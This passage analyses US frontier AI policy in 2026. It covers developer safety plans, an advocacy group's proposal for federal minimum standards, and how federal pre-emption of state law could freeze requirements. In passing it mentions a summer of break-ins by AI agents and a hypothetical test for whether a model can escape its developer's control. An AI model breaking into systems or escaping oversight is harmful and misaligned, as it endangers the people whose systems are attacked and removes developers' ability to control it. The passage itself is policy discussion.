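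*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a procedure for using developers' plans as a stepping stone to binding standards. Developers would file their plans with a federal regulator, which would periodically set minimum standards for all of them. The regulator would draw on the companies' published commitments, the findings of government examiners and independent research. Each time, it could tighten the standards but could not allow a lower margin of safety than before.

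ARI also distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer follows its plan, from adequacy, which is whether the plan meets the federal minimum. An examiner could therefore fault a developer that had followed a weak plan exactly. Private auditors might eventually help check compliance, but ARI would never let them take over judging adequacy.

A developer may hesitate to adopt a costly safeguard if it expects the regulator to make the safeguard a permanent requirement. A company that already has the safeguard might welcome the requirement, since its rivals would have to pay for it too. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how expensive the safeguard is and who is ahead.

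### What changed the debate

Federal politicians have moved towards standards since spring 2026, but the plans do not seem to be the main reason. Bullock and CSIS both trace the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The break-ins by AI agents followed that summer. In September a coalition including ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government rather than the companies set binding standards, citing those incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

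The plans did shape what the bills contain. Bullock says that parts of the Great American AI Act copy California's law almost word for word, and ARI considered developers' existing tests when choosing which risks its plans must cover. As with California's refineries, earlier planning seems to have given legislators a starting point once an alarming event made them willing to act.

Meanwhile, the federal government has been blocking models without publishing a standard for doing so. On 12 June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. In August ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.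 Even a developer with an excellent plan may not know whether the government will let it release its model, so the industry also has a reason to want written standards.

### How pre-emption could stop the law at plans

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. If it required only safety plans and barred states from requiring more, those plans would be the most that American law required of developers.

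Suppose Congress passes such a law in January 2027 and blocks state rules on developing AI models for three years. In 2028, researchers find a reliable test for whether a model can escape its developer's control, and California wants to require every large developer's models to pass it before release. The state cannot enforce that requirement until 2030, or later if Congress extends the ban.

The Great American AI Act would have blocked state law in this way for three years, but only laws "specifically regulating" the development of models, not laws on how people use them. That was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect, so a state could not avoid the block by presenting a rule on training as a rule on sales. The Supreme Court earlier struck down a California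 ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses.

Bullock would accept federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing the states' equivalent rules. He objects that the draft would also have blocked stronger laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, so with states blocked, a framework that was reasonable in 2026 could remain in place long after advances in AI models had made it inadequate.

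The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead barred states from imposing *new* substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, federal rules would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, while states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. The bill also made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a later administration could not have used export controls for that purpose, as the government did in June.

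Companies can promote weak federal rules for the same reason. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. This is a prediction, but it describes how substitution would work in practice, because Congress rarely revisits a subject soon after passing a law on it.

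Pre-emption can leave room for stronger state rules. Under ARI's blueprint, obeying federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. California could therefore still adopt its escape test in 2028 if the federal rules had nothing as strong. Developers would avoid duplicate paperwork, though they might still face different standards in different states. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors likewise call its rules "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

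As of 4 December 2026, none of the three main bills in Congress had passed, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act had the only Republican backer. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte, who has long wanted federal law to replace state AI laws, so pre-emption could return as a condition of his support.
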